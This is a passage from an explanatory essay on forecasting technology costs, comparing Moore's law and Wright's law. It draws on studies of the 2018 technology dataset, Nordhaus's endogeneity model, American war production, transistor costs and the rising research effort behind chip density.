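Technologies in the data whose experience grew less smoothly are more informative. The table below lists eight whose yearly growth in log experience had a standard deviation above 0.1. The last two columns give the yearly variation in log cost that each law leaves unexplained over the full record, so a smaller number means a closer fit.

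| Technology | Variation in growth of experience | Unexplained by Moore's law | Unexplained by Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser diode | 0.633 | 0.202 | 0.227 |
| Wind turbine | 0.337 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Primary magnesium | 0.211 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| Titanium sponge | 0.196 | 0.099 | 0.075 |
| Polystyrene | 0.149 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Photovoltaics | 0.133 | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Hard disk drive | 0.128 | 0.314 | 0.364 |
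| Transistor | 0.122 | 0.240 | 0.226 |

Each law fits four of the eight technologies better, although magnesium is practically a tie. The best case for Wright's law is titanium sponge, the porous metal used to make titanium products, and the best case for Moore's law is hard disk drives. If cost responded quickly and only to experience, Wright's law should have done better.

But the comparison is a harsh test of Wright's law. It relates each year's change in cost to growth in experience over roughly the year before, and a company may need several years to use its experience to cut costs. Some of the records also contain prices, which can rise during the same boom that increases production. The mixed result counts against a rapid effect of experience on recorded costs, but a slower effect could still exist.

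### Alberth's opposite result

By contrast, *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve* (Alberth, 2008) found that experience curves clearly outperformed a time trend.

Alberth (2006), in *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, had applied an earlier version of this test to 12 technologies, including gas turbines, solar panels, memory chips, the Ford Model T and Brazilian ethanol. It tested the experience curve but did not compare it with forecasts based on time. Alberth started with the first two data points of each series and fitted a straight line to log price against log cumulative output. He used the line to forecast the price after one to six more doublings of output, and compared each forecast with the actual price. He then added one data point, refitted the line to all the data so far, and repeated the forecasts. This gave up to 130 forecasts at a horizon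 of one doubling.

In Alberth's data, one doubling typically took two to six years and three took about six to twelve. At long horizons the sample is weighted towards fast-growing products, since a slow-growing one may not double six times in its whole record. Only four of the twelve technologies had enough data for six doublings: single-cycle gas turbines, solar panels, memory chips and laser diodes.

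The early part of a technology's history may explain much of the disagreement with the 2018 study. Suppose a factory makes 100 units a year from the day it opens, with a learning rate of 20%. Cumulative output doubles after one more year, then after two more, then after four more. If a unit costs \$100 in the first year, it costs \$80 in the second, \$64 in the fourth and \$41 in the sixteenth. A time trend fitted through the first and fourth years falls by 14% a year and gives about \$11 for the sixteenth, while the experience curve gives the correct \$41.

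Alberth noted that doublings take longer as experience accumulates, but the technologies he studied were still growing, so the effect would be milder than in the example. Lafond and colleagues corrected for missing early production by assuming steady growth, which removes much of this slowdown from their data. They also fitted the time trend over a moving window, so it could adjust when improvement slowed, whereas a line fitted to the whole history is still influenced by the early years.

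Alberth chose technologies that were still growing and, except for nuclear power, had records long enough to forecast at least three doublings. He acknowledged that all of them had been somewhat successful and might not represent technologies in general. Results from a dozen successful technologies cannot outweigh the near-tie on 51, but they are a reason to expect experience to forecast better than time when the growth of experience slows or speeds up considerably.

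He also found that experience-curve forecasts were roughly unbiased when errors were measured in logarithms, but too low on average in dollars. If a forecast of \$10 is equally likely to be too low or too high by a factor of two, the actual cost is \$20 half the time and \$5 the other half, for an average of \$12.50. A budget based on an experience curve will therefore tend to be too low unless it includes a correction.

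### Business as usual and the effect of a policy

Lafond and colleagues conclude that Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate for a business-as-usual forecast, in which production keeps growing as before. To predict the effect of a policy that would change production, such as a subsidy, they conclude that Wright's law is more useful, provided that production actually causes costs to fall.

A policy forecast also requires a much better estimate of the exponent. Suppose that a subsidy doubles the growth of log experience from 0.10 to 0.20 a year for ten years. With an exponent of -0.33, this lowers the final cost by an extra 28%. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of an exponent estimated from five years of steady 0.10 growth is 0.45, which is larger than the exponent. Thirty years of data reduce the standard error to 0.18, but the extra fall could still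 plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%.

Such estimates can be badly wrong, as they were for Brazilian ethanol. Alberth used experience curves to forecast how much extra money buyers would have to spend on ethanol before it became as cheap as petrol. Buyers had spent about 70% of the eventual total before the forecast came within a factor of ten of it.

The standard errors above also assume that none of the past fall in cost was due to the passage of time alone. If the regression includes a separate time trend, the exponent can be estimated only from fluctuations in the growth of experience. When these have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, as in the factory example, even thirty years of data give a standard error of about 0.8, which is too large to distinguish a strong effect of production from none. With a standard deviation of 50 points, the standard error would be less than 0.04.

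## American war production, 1940–1945

Peacetime production usually grows too steadily to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. It also responds to price, so falling costs may be the cause of part of a product's experience rather than the result, which economists call reverse causality. American arms production in the Second World War largely avoids both problems, because output rose steeply and then fell, and the armed forces bought weapons whether or not they were getting cheaper.

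### How a falling price can create an experience curve

Nordhaus (2011), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, uses a small model to show how far an experience curve can mislead. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate it before turning to the war. Suppose that unit cost $c$ depends on experience $Z$ and on a time trend:

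$$c_t = c_0\,Z_t^{-b}\,e^{-at}$$

Here $b$ is the true effect of experience, and $a$ is the yearly rate at which cost would fall if experience stood still. Suppose also that price equals unit cost and that buyers respond to it:

$$Q_t = D_0\,c_t^{-\varepsilon}\,e^{dt}$$

$Q$ is output, $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%), and $d$ is the rate at which demand would grow at a constant price. If output grows exponentially, experience grows at the same rate. Writing $g_c$ for the yearly change in log cost and $g_Z$ for the yearly growth of log experience, the two equations become

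$$g_c = -a - b\,g_Z \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_Z = d - \varepsilon\,g_c$$

Each rate depends on the other. Solving the pair gives

$$g_c = -\frac{a + bd}{1 - b\varepsilon} \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_Z = \frac{a\varepsilon + d}{1 - b\varepsilon}$$

An ordinary experience curve has no time term, so its exponent is simply the ratio of these two rates:

$$\frac{g_c}{g_Z} = -\frac{a + bd}{a\varepsilon + d}$$

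This equals the true value, $-b$, if $a$ is zero, meaning that only experience lowers the cost. Suppose a product has $a = 0.02$, $b = 0.10$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $d = 0.05$. Its cost falls by about 2.8% a year and its experience grows by about 7.8% a year. The curve's exponent is $-0.025/0.07$, or about -0.36, compared with a true exponent of -0.10. A government that trusted the curve would expect a doubling of experience to cut the cost by 22%, but the actual cut would be 7%.

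A product's costs can follow an experience curve even if experience has no effect on them. In one of Nordhaus's examples, outside progress lowers costs by 1% a year, demand grows by 4% a year at a constant price, the price elasticity of demand is 1 and $b$ is zero. The curve still has an exponent of -0.2. If demand grew only because the price was falling, the exponent would be -1, and cost would appear to halve with each doubling. Nordhaus worries that overstated learning coefficients bias climate and energy models towards the wrong technologies, because these models select technologies partly by their expected future costs.

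Price-insensitive demand does not solve the problem by itself. With $\varepsilon = 0$ in the main example, cost falls by 2.5% a year while experience grows by 5%, so the estimated exponent is -0.50, which is worse than before. Demand now grows at a constant rate, so the exponent still includes the whole time trend. Recovering $b$ requires a time term in the regression and variation in the growth of experience that comes from something other than cost. If experience grows fastest in years when a chance drop in price attracts buyers, the regression will attribute that drop to learning.

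Nordhaus's tests on American data show that estimates of learning become unstable when cumulative output grows too smoothly. Using productivity in US business outside farming from 1948 to 2007, he estimated a learning coefficient of 0.28 from cumulative output alone. When he added a time trend, the coefficient rose to 2.15, which taken literally means that productivity more than quadruples each time cumulative output doubles. He also tested 34 industries. Using cumulative output alone, only four had a coefficient between 0 and 0.5, the range he considers plausible. Adding a time trend gave coefficients that had almost no correlation (0.009) with the first set. The same combined equation gave erratic forecasts in the 2013 test.

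### Orders that followed the battlefield

US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. In 1940, price was one of twelve criteria officials used to place contracts. By March 1942, the War Production Board used only three: speed of delivery, saving the best facilities for the most difficult items, and choosing firms that needed the least extra machinery. In August 1943, a board reviewing the War Department's purchasing declared that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

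Cost still played some part. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the government may have favoured the cheaper of two similar aircraft, and that an efficient supplier could hope for further orders. But most manufacturers were working close to capacity, so officials could do little to move orders to the cheapest one.

Orders also changed with the fighting, so production did not follow a smooth curve. Ford started building the M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and by September was making 400 a month. Output had dropped sharply by the spring of 1944 and then only partly recovered. By June 1945 Ford had built 3,773. Yet the labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously, and plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales, it lies roughly on a straight line.

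The M-20 is good evidence against Goddard's law, under which its cost should have risen when monthly output collapsed. It is less useful for deciding whether experience or elapsed time better predicts cost, because both kept increasing after September 1943. To separate the two, researchers need data on many products whose production started, peaked and stopped at different dates.

Experience and time remained correlated in the war economy, at 0.81, 0.59 and 0.86 in the three datasets that Lafond and colleagues assembled. An earlier study of the chemical industry had reported correlations above 0.90 among production, cumulative production and time. The wartime correlations are lower, but two of the three are still high enough to make the estimates sensitive to small changes in method.

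### Three sets of wartime records

The largest set of monthly data consists of 152 series on labour hours per unit. Of these, 124 cover aircraft at particular plants, five cover types of ship, and 23 cover Ford products, mostly vehicles and engines. The Ford figures come from an internal company record and had not appeared in print before.

Labour hours are only part of cost, so the researchers took total unit costs from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. It lists an "early" and a "late" cost for many munitions, 523 of which they matched to monthly production records. Their third source is a set of ten indices of contract prices from 1942 to 1945, covering the War Department as a whole, the Army Air Forces, the Army Service Forces and each of its seven services.

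The main regression relates the change in log cost to the growth of log experience:

$$\Delta \ln C = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta \ln Z$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the time trend, the average monthly change in log cost when experience is not growing. The coefficient $\beta$ is the experience exponent. Each of the 523 products has only two costs, so the researchers used the change between the two dates and multiplied $\alpha$ by the number of months between them. They assumed that all products in a dataset share the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so differences in the products' production histories help to separate the effects of time and experience.

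The 2020 working paper gives these results:

| Data | Monthly fall in cost | Monthly growth of experience | Experience exponent | Monthly fall from the time trend | Time trend's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 6.6% | 20.1% | -0.22 | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 7.4% | -0.06 | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 3.5% | -0.11 | 0.4% | 54% |

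In the labour-hours data, experience grew by 20.1% a month. With an exponent of -0.22, that growth accounts for a fall in labour hours of about 4.4% a month, and the time trend accounts for the other 2.2%. The exponents correspond to learning rates of about 14%, 4% and 7% per doubling. Including monthly output had little effect, so the researchers found no convincing evidence of economies of scale.

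Labour hours fell about eight times as fast as the two measures of cost. Most of the labour series are for aircraft, which improved unusually quickly, and manufacturers also installed machinery that reduced labour more than cost.

Without a time trend, the regressions show the bias that Nordhaus predicted. Their exponents were -0.25 for labour hours, -0.10 for unit costs and -0.19 for contract prices. An ordinary experience curve would have overstated the effect of experience by nearly 80% for unit costs and contract prices, but by less than 20% for labour hours.

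Lafond and colleagues concluded in 2020 that experience and the time trend contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, their 2022 article in the *Journal of Economic History*, keeps that conclusion and describes the contributions as being "in roughly similar proportions".

### How firm the even split is

The contract prices are the weakest of the three sources. The regression uses only seven of the ten indices. Two of the others are totals that overlap with the rest. The third covers the Quartermaster Corps, which bought common goods such as clothing, and the researchers left it out because its prices rose, behaving very differently from the rest. Even without it, the exponent of -0.11 is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

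The estimated exponent also depends on the assumption that every service had the same time trend. Giving each service its own trend changed the exponent from -0.106 to 0.004, with a standard error of 0.083, so the data neither rule out the original estimate nor support it. The exponent for labour hours barely changed, staying at -0.21.

The labour data give strong evidence that experience mattered, but they do not establish how much of the fall in labour hours was due to experience and how much to the time trend. A regression on the levels of labour hours and experience, instead of their monthly changes, gave an exponent of -0.30 and a time trend of 0.4% a month, which is about 6% of the total fall. A regression on monthly changes that used the previous month's experience gave an exponent of -0.11 and a time trend of 3.6% a month, or about 55% of the fall. The exponent was highly significant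 in each regression.

The result was similar for the 523 products. Prices rose during the war, and it is unclear whether the handbook's costs already allow for this, so Lafond and colleagues added a general index of producer prices. The exponent barely changed, from -0.055 to -0.061, but the time trend changed sign and was no longer statistically significant. Producer prices and time probably rose too closely together for the regression to separate their effects, since it also implausibly implied that higher input prices made weapons much cheaper. In both datasets, the estimated effect of experience is therefore more reliable than the 33% or 60% that the regression attributes to time.

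#### Production before the war

The size of the experience effect depends on how much experience manufacturers had when the records began. Because the usual assumption of steady exponential growth would make little sense for wartime weapons, Lafond and colleagues estimated this experience from the ratio of pre-war to wartime production in each broad category. They applied that ratio to each product in the category. Manufacturers had built roughly 60,000 aircraft before the war and 300,000 during it, a ratio of 0.20. They made 680 P-61 Black Widow fighters during the war, so Lafond and colleagues set the initial experience for that model at about 136 planes.

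The ratio of earlier production to wartime production varied widely between goods. Before the war, truck makers had produced about twice as many trucks as they made during it, while the country had built 799 tanks in the First World War and built 86,333 in the Second. For other goods, such as clothing and construction machinery, the researchers had to make a rough judgement.

It is odd for a starting value to depend on later output. If the army orders twice as many of a new fighter, the method doubles the number that manufacturers supposedly built before production began. But a fighter plant does start with some experience, because its engineers have worked on other aircraft, and a count of a single model's output would not include that experience.

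Doubling or halving all the estimated ratios for the contract data did not fundamentally change the main result. If the ratios were twenty times too high, the time trend would explain the entire fall in contract prices. But the researchers think the time trend's share cannot exceed about 70% with any plausible starting values.

The main labour results include no such correction and count experience in each series from zero. This is partly why experience in those data grows by 20% a month while output grows by only 4.4%. The first few units multiply recorded experience many times over, even at a plant whose managers had built aeroplanes for years.

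#### Research and design

Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research spending for individual products. Federal research grew rapidly during the war, so if it lowered production costs, it probably inflated the estimates of both the experience effect and the time trend. They doubt the bias is large, because military research often aimed at better weapons rather than cheaper ones.

A better weapon can cost more to build, but design changes were limited. Factories mostly built standard models, and separate centres modified the aircraft for particular uses. This makes the cost figures easier to interpret and brings them close to Wright's original claim. However, the wartime exponents may not apply to products whose design keeps changing, such as solar panels or computer chips.

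Costs fell sharply with experience for some products and hardly at all for others, so the average exponent is a poor guide to how much extra orders would lower the cost of any one product. Lafond and colleagues recommend that governments check whether a product's own costs have fallen with experience before paying to increase its production.

### What happened inside the plants

A large collection of cost series can show that production mattered, but not what the producers did. Three closer studies, of a bomber plant, the Liberty shipyards and the aircraft industry, raise doubts about whether learning from repetition explains the results.

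Mishina studied Boeing's Seattle plant, which made the B-17 bomber, and took account of its machinery and buildings. He found that productivity stopped growing when Boeing scaled production down, whereas Wright's law predicts that it would keep growing, but more slowly.

Mishina proposed a different measure of experience, the highest rate of output that the plant had reached so far. If a plant goes from 100 planes a month to 300 and then falls back to 200, its cumulative output keeps rising, but its highest rate stays at 300. In his account, a plant improves when managers and workers have to solve the new problems that come with a faster pace, and repeating what they can already do adds little.

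Lafond and colleagues reply that Mishina's result does not generalise to their data. The M-20 is a clear exception to his result, since its labour hours kept falling after output had peaked. Their data are much broader than his, so they should count for more on whether improvement usually stops when output falls. However, they did not know how much capital their plants had, as Mishina did for his.

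The best-known wartime case is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship. Sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of them over four years, according to *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999). The labour needed for each ship fell by more than half between December 1941 and December 1944. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the improvement to learning by the workers and the yards, but capital also turned out to be important.

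Thompson collected archival data on investment and ship quality. In his 1997 working paper, he found that higher output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, was associated with more capital per worker and lower quality. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures that threatened its crew's lives. Changes in capital per worker, ship quality, production technology and how fully the yard used its capacity together accounted for virtually all the increase in output per worker.

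That is a stronger claim than he makes in his 2001 article, where he reports that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new capital data and that part of the gain came at the expense of quality. The narrower claim still weakens a simple reading of the labour figures, because a yard that saves hours by building ships more likely to crack has not learned to make the same ship more cheaply.

None of the 152 labour series, five of which are for ships, comes with a measure of capital. The exponent of -0.22 may therefore reflect the effects of new machinery as well as learning. This matters less for someone who only wants to know whether large orders reduce labour per unit, since large orders are a reason to buy machinery. It matters a great deal for extrapolation, because once a yard has installed its cranes and welding equipment, the next doubling of cumulative output may not save as much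 labour.

### Aircraft plants short of capacity

Total military demand may not have depended on cost, but the government still had to choose a plant for each order. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, points out that the government sent aircraft orders to the plants it expected to deliver fastest. Ordinary learning regressions on the aircraft data show that productivity improved before production increased, which suggests that some plants got more orders because they were improving.

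He solved this by using shifts in military strategy. Whether the country wanted more bombers or more fighters depended mainly on the war, not on any one plant's efficiency. For a bomber plant, he therefore used the monthly bomber output of all the other plants to isolate changes in demand that the plant's own performance had not caused. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. His data cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, and record the hours that went into the last plane delivered each month. They include hours on parts bought from others, so a manager could not improve the figure by sending work elsewhere.

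In the average plant, each additional 1% of demand raised productivity by about a third of 1%. Productivity here means output for a given amount of labour and capital, adjusted for how intensively the plant used its machines. More machinery or longer shifts therefore cannot easily explain this result, although they might explain the labour data.

In the year after an increase in demand, plants that were already using their capacity heavily at the start of the war had 60% to 100% more productivity growth than others. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". These plants moved about 10% of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months, while plants with spare capacity did not increase their outsourcing. They also limited absenteeism better, and there is some evidence that they were more likely to replace nearly handmade production with standard parts and production lines.

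Ilzetzki's evidence that demand itself raised productivity is better than that of earlier studies, but it does not confirm Wright's law in its usual form. Under that law, two plants with the same exponent get the same benefit from the same percentage growth in cumulative output. Ilzetzki found that the benefit depended on how much of its capacity a plant was already using. His result is closer to Mishina's idea that people improve production when they have to exceed what they have done before. A forecaster who applied an exponent from the crowded factories of 1943 to a plant with idle machines would probably overestimate the productivity gain.

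### What an exogenous time trend can mean

The 33%, 60% and 54% in the table reflect the time trend, which is the average fall in cost that remains after the regression has allowed for the product's own experience. A regression with a time term cannot establish that the passage of time alone caused this fall.

Much of an industry's time trend may be progress made elsewhere. A better machine tool lowers the cost of aircraft engines even if the engine makers have learned nothing. Aircraft makers can also copy a method from car makers, and improvements in transport or management can help every factory at once. Economists call these sources exogenous because they lie outside the production of the particular product. They still result from somebody's work, and the toolmaker's progress may well follow the toolmaker's own cumulative output. In that case, one industry's experience appears as a time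 trend in another.

Earlier work by Bahk and Gort on individual plants fits this explanation. Lafond and colleagues report that the effect of calendar time disappeared or reversed when Bahk and Gort accounted for how modern a plant's equipment was. The apparent industry-wide learning over time seemed to have come from the new machines.

Lafond and colleagues looked for such spillovers by adding total war production, and then cumulative war production, to their regressions. The effects were inconsistent across the three datasets and rarely significant. This counts against the idea that all war industries learned from each other at the same rate, but it is much weaker evidence about particular links, such as the one between car makers and aircraft plants. Total war production also would not capture progress in civilian industry or university laboratories.

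Errors in measuring experience can also distort the estimated time trend. Workers may forget some of what they have learned, in which case recent production should count for more than older production. When Lafond and colleagues allowed for this in the labour data, using the same weapons and dates, the best-fitting version had experience losing 9% of its value each month, and the time trend's share rose from 33% to 46%.

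The speed of the wartime trend is another reason to doubt that the passage of time alone caused it. A fall of 0.4% a month is about 5% a year, and the trend in labour hours is about 23% a year. Nordhaus's estimate for US business from 1948 to 2007, with no separate allowance for learning, was about 1% a year. The comparison is rough because the products and measures differ, but it would be strange if time alone had at least five times as much effect between 1942 and 1945. More likely, the trend includes the effects of other efforts that the war had accelerated, such as research.

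A forecaster can use a time trend without knowing its sources, but must assume they will continue. For the invented device, an even split between time and experience gives a fall of 6.9% a year after the growth of experience slows, but only if progress elsewhere continues at its old pace. If the recession that slows the device's production also closes the toolmakers' laboratories, the time trend will slow too, and the fall will be smaller than 6.9% a year.

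## Computer chips over the long run

Military orders rose and collapsed within a few years, while the cost of a transistor and the number made have changed fairly steadily for decades. That steadiness made forecasting by elapsed time famous, but it also makes the method hard to test.

### What Moore claimed in 1965 and 1975

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) forecast the number of components per chip that would make each component cheapest. Putting more components on the same piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. But as circuits become more complex, a larger share of them fail, and eventually the losses outweigh the savings. Moore put the cheapest number at 50 in 1965 and observed that it had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975.

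Moore drew his line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*. Moore (1975) later expected progress to slow. He thought that cleverer circuits and devices could increase component density at most another fourfold, and that the doubling time for the component count would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. This would halve the yearly growth in the natural log of the count, from 0.69 to 0.35. Mollick (2006) finds it curious that people came to call Moore's law "the only stable ruler", given its record.

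The general form of Moore's law is about cost, which Moore also forecast. He expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970, a fall of about 37% a year. His forecast for larger circuits assumed that manufacturers could produce them in moderate quantities. He also thought manufacturers could make far more of their chips work, but that this would take engineering effort, which they would make only if it was profitable. So even in the original paper, progress depended on production and effort as well as on the date.

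The number of transistors on a chip and the cost of each transistor can change at different rates. If a chip's price stays the same while its transistor count doubles every two years, the cost per transistor falls by 29% a year. In Lafond and colleagues' data, it fell by 39% a year, halving about every 17 months.

### Transistors and DRAM in the 2018 data

The table gives the full-sample estimates for transistors and DRAM from the 2018 dataset, along with the ratio of the two growth rates and the learning rate calculated from them.

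| | Transistor | DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Years of data | 38 | 37 |
| Yearly change in log cost | -0.498 | -0.446 |
| Yearly growth of log experience | 0.582 | 0.634 |
| First rate divided by the second | -0.856 | -0.703 |
| Fitted experience exponent | -0.849 | -0.680 |
| Learning rate | 44% | 38% |

Over the whole record, the cost of a transistor fell by a factor of about 100 million, while experience grew about two-billion-fold. For steady growth, Sahal's identity gives both exponents as ratios of the two average rates, and the fitted exponents are within 1% and 4% of those ratios. The good fit of the experience curve is therefore no evidence that production lowered the cost.

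If cumulative transistor production grew half as fast, Wright's law would forecast a 22% yearly fall in cost instead of 39%. After five years, a transistor would cost 29% of its starting price under Wright's law and 8% under Moore's law.

Past growth in experience has fluctuated too little to separate the effect of experience from that of time. If a regression on the transistor data included a separate time trend, the standard error of the exponent on experience would be about 0.3. That is too large to reliably distinguish an exponent of -0.85, with experience explaining the entire fall, from -0.42, with experience explaining half. For DRAM, Moore's law and Wright's law leave almost the same yearly variation in log cost unexplained, 0.383 for Moore's and 0.380 for Wright's.

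Chips also have a problem that beer and aircraft mostly lack, because the unit of production is itself a measure of technical progress. Suppose a factory makes the same number of chips every year at the same cost per chip, but doubles the number of transistors on each chip every two years. Its output of transistors then doubles every two years, and its cost per transistor halves. Once early production is a small share of the cumulative total, its cost per transistor plotted against cumulative transistor output will follow an experience curve with an exponent of -1, even if the number of chips it makes has no effect on cost.

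Denser chips could explain much of the measured growth in transistor experience. If all chips had followed the two-year doubling in transistors per chip, density would account for 0.35 of the yearly growth of 0.58 in log output, and the number of chips for only 0.23. The real mix of chips was more complicated, but a forecaster who wants to know whether making more chips lowers cost should not count each additional transistor on a chip as additional manufacturing experience.

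### Information technology since the nineteenth century

A longer record makes it possible to check whether progress per year is constant. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) uses a historical database that Koh and Magee published in 2006. The database covers data storage, data transmission and computation, with two measures for each, one adjusted for cost. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. The computing data run from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and the storage data from punch cards to optical disks.

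The researchers kept only the data points that set a new record. They then fitted a curve that can grow exponentially, more slowly or faster:

$$y(t) = \left[1 + \lambda(\alpha + \beta t)\right]^{1/\lambda}$$

Here $y$ is performance, $t$ is the year, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the curve's level and speed. The shape depends on $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. To see what other values mean, take the logarithm and differentiate:

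$$\frac{d \ln y}{dt} = \frac{\beta}{1 + \lambda(\alpha + \beta t)}$$

The doubling time is about $\ln 2$ divided by this growth rate, so it changes by $\lambda \ln 2$ years each year. With $\lambda = -0.05$, for example, a doubling time of 5 years in 1900 would shrink to about 1.5 years by 2000.

In all six series, $\lambda$ was negative and statistically significant, so progress sped up. This counts against a constant time trend over the whole period. A forecaster who had measured the early rate and extended it would have greatly underestimated later computers.

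The data are less clear about the form of the acceleration. With a negative $\lambda$, the doubling time eventually reaches zero and performance becomes infinite, which is physically impossible. (In the invented example, this would happen around 2044.) The researchers' estimates of when this would happen were too uncertain to be useful. They also tried two exponential trends joined at a break. After a penalty for its additional constant, this model scored better than the smooth curve on five of the six measures, but the differences were too small to rank the two.

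Even if the trends had a break, a constant yearly rate could still hold for decades within one generation of technology. The evidence is therefore stronger against a single rate from mechanical calculators to microchips than against a constant rate for microchips alone. Also, because the machines were selected for setting records, the curves show the best available performance, which can improve at a different rate from average cost.

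Wright's law could explain the acceleration if the growth of experience also sped up, but the 2011 study has no output data to test this. A unit of output would also be hard to choose, because counting bits stored or calculations done would again include technical progress in the measure of experience. The study therefore weakens the case for the simplest time index but does not show that an output index would do better.

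### Eighteen times the research effort

Measuring research spending avoids this problem with units. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain the measurement in an earlier working paper with the same title. They added up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers around the world, then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of "effective researchers" the firms could have hired with the money, although they spent some of it on equipment and materials. This method gives less weight to less talented researchers if firms pay them less.

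For progress, they used the yearly growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which they took to be a steady 35% from 1971 to 2014. They defined research productivity by the equation

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{effective researchers}$$

If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, productivity must fall to an eighteenth of its earlier level. That is an average fall of 6.8% a year, so the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep up that growth rate.

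#### What constant effort might have achieved

A common explanation is that each further improvement becomes harder as a technology advances. The blog Nintil gives a simple version of this model, in which $A$ is the number of transistors on a chip, $S$ is the number of researchers, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the work gets harder:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \alpha A^{-\beta} S$$

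Growth of 35% a year for 43 years multiplies the transistor count by about three million. If research productivity falls 18-fold over the same period, $\beta$ must be about 0.19. As a rough estimate from the model with those values, if the firms had kept their research effort at its 1971 level, growth would have slowed from 35% to about 9% a year by 2014, and the transistor count would have risen about 1,100-fold instead of three-million-fold.

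The model also shows how rising effort can produce a steady calendar trend. For the growth rate to stay constant, $S$ must grow fast enough to offset the fall in $A^{-\beta}$, so that

$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{\text{growth rate of } S}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.19$, research effort that grows by a little under 7% a year yields 35% yearly growth in the transistor count. If effort grew half as fast, the transistor count would eventually grow half as fast too. This is close to Sahal's identity, with research in place of production. A forecaster who looked only at the dates would see a regular law until the growth of research spending changed.

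But the data alone cannot prove that the additional effort was necessary. The equation for research productivity assumes that progress is proportional to the number of researchers. The data would look the same if time alone had driven progress and most of the additional researchers had achieved nothing. Someone who favours the time index could point out that progress did not speed up when effort rose 18-fold.

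That reading is hard to believe, because transistors shrink only when someone designs the new process and builds the equipment, and firms would have had good reason to cut research that achieved nothing. Bloom and colleagues also mention that people often treat the doubling as a target for research programmes. If managers hire as many researchers as they need to stay on schedule, elapsed time will predict progress well because effort adjusts to the schedule. Such a forecast is useful as long as the firms can afford to keep up, but it does not show what would happen if they stopped trying.

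The loss from holding effort constant also depends on why the work became harder and what help came from outside. Suppose the number of transistors that one researcher could add to a chip each year had grown with elapsed time, at the average rate in the data, because other industries supplied better tools. Constant effort would then have raised the transistor count about 200,000-fold, which is far less than three million-fold but far more than the simple model's 1,100-fold. We cannot tell from the steady trend which estimate is closer.

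### Objections to the measure of effort

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the fall in research productivity follows from how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. Under that definition, a constant flow of ideas produces constant percentage growth. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. This is a good objection to the claim that ideas in general are harder to find, but it matters less for forecasting Moore's law, because the number of researchers working to keep chips on the trend rose by the same factor under either definition.

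Which research is counted matters more. Intel worked on much more than transistors by the end of the period, and only 8% of its patents in 2010 were for semiconductors, down from 75% in 1970. When Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each firm's research was relevant, the estimated increase in effort fell from 18-fold to 8-fold. Other ways of adding up research across the industry gave increases of 11-fold and 26-fold. Counting only Intel gave a 347-fold increase, but this mostly reflects the growth of one company, which accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

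Guzey and colleagues show how further assumptions could shrink the increase:

- Halving the factor of 8 leaves 4, if firms now spread their semiconductor research over twice as many uses, such as solar cells and sensors.
- A fall in the typical researcher's ability from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile could remove the rest, on their estimate that such a fall cuts the ideas per person to a quarter.
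- If older, more bureaucratic firms make it twice as hard to produce ideas and put them into production, the estimated effort needed would be half what it was in 1971.

They present this as a hypothetical exercise and think it extremely unlikely that the required effort stayed constant. The first assumption is plausible, though the factor of two is a guess. The ability estimate is much weaker, because it relies on how often mathematically gifted young Americans later obtained patents, doctorates or publications. The wage adjustment may already correct for part of any decline in ability. Bureaucracy would help explain why research became less productive, but a badly run firm that needs twice as many people still has to hire them.

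The argument that the calendar trend depended on growing effort holds even if effort grew only fourfold rather than 18-fold. The transistor count actually rose three-million-fold. In the simple model, constant effort would have raised it about 11,500-fold if the true increase in effort was fourfold, or 3,200-fold if it was eightfold.

Duplication is another possible problem, because 18 teams working on the same question may not learn 18 times as much as one. In one version of their calculation, Bloom and colleagues allow for this by raising the number of researchers to the power of 0.75, which turns an 18-fold increase into about a 9-fold one. They also acknowledge that their result would be misleading if they had missed more research in the early years than in the later ones, and they tried to reduce this bias by including firms that are no longer well known.

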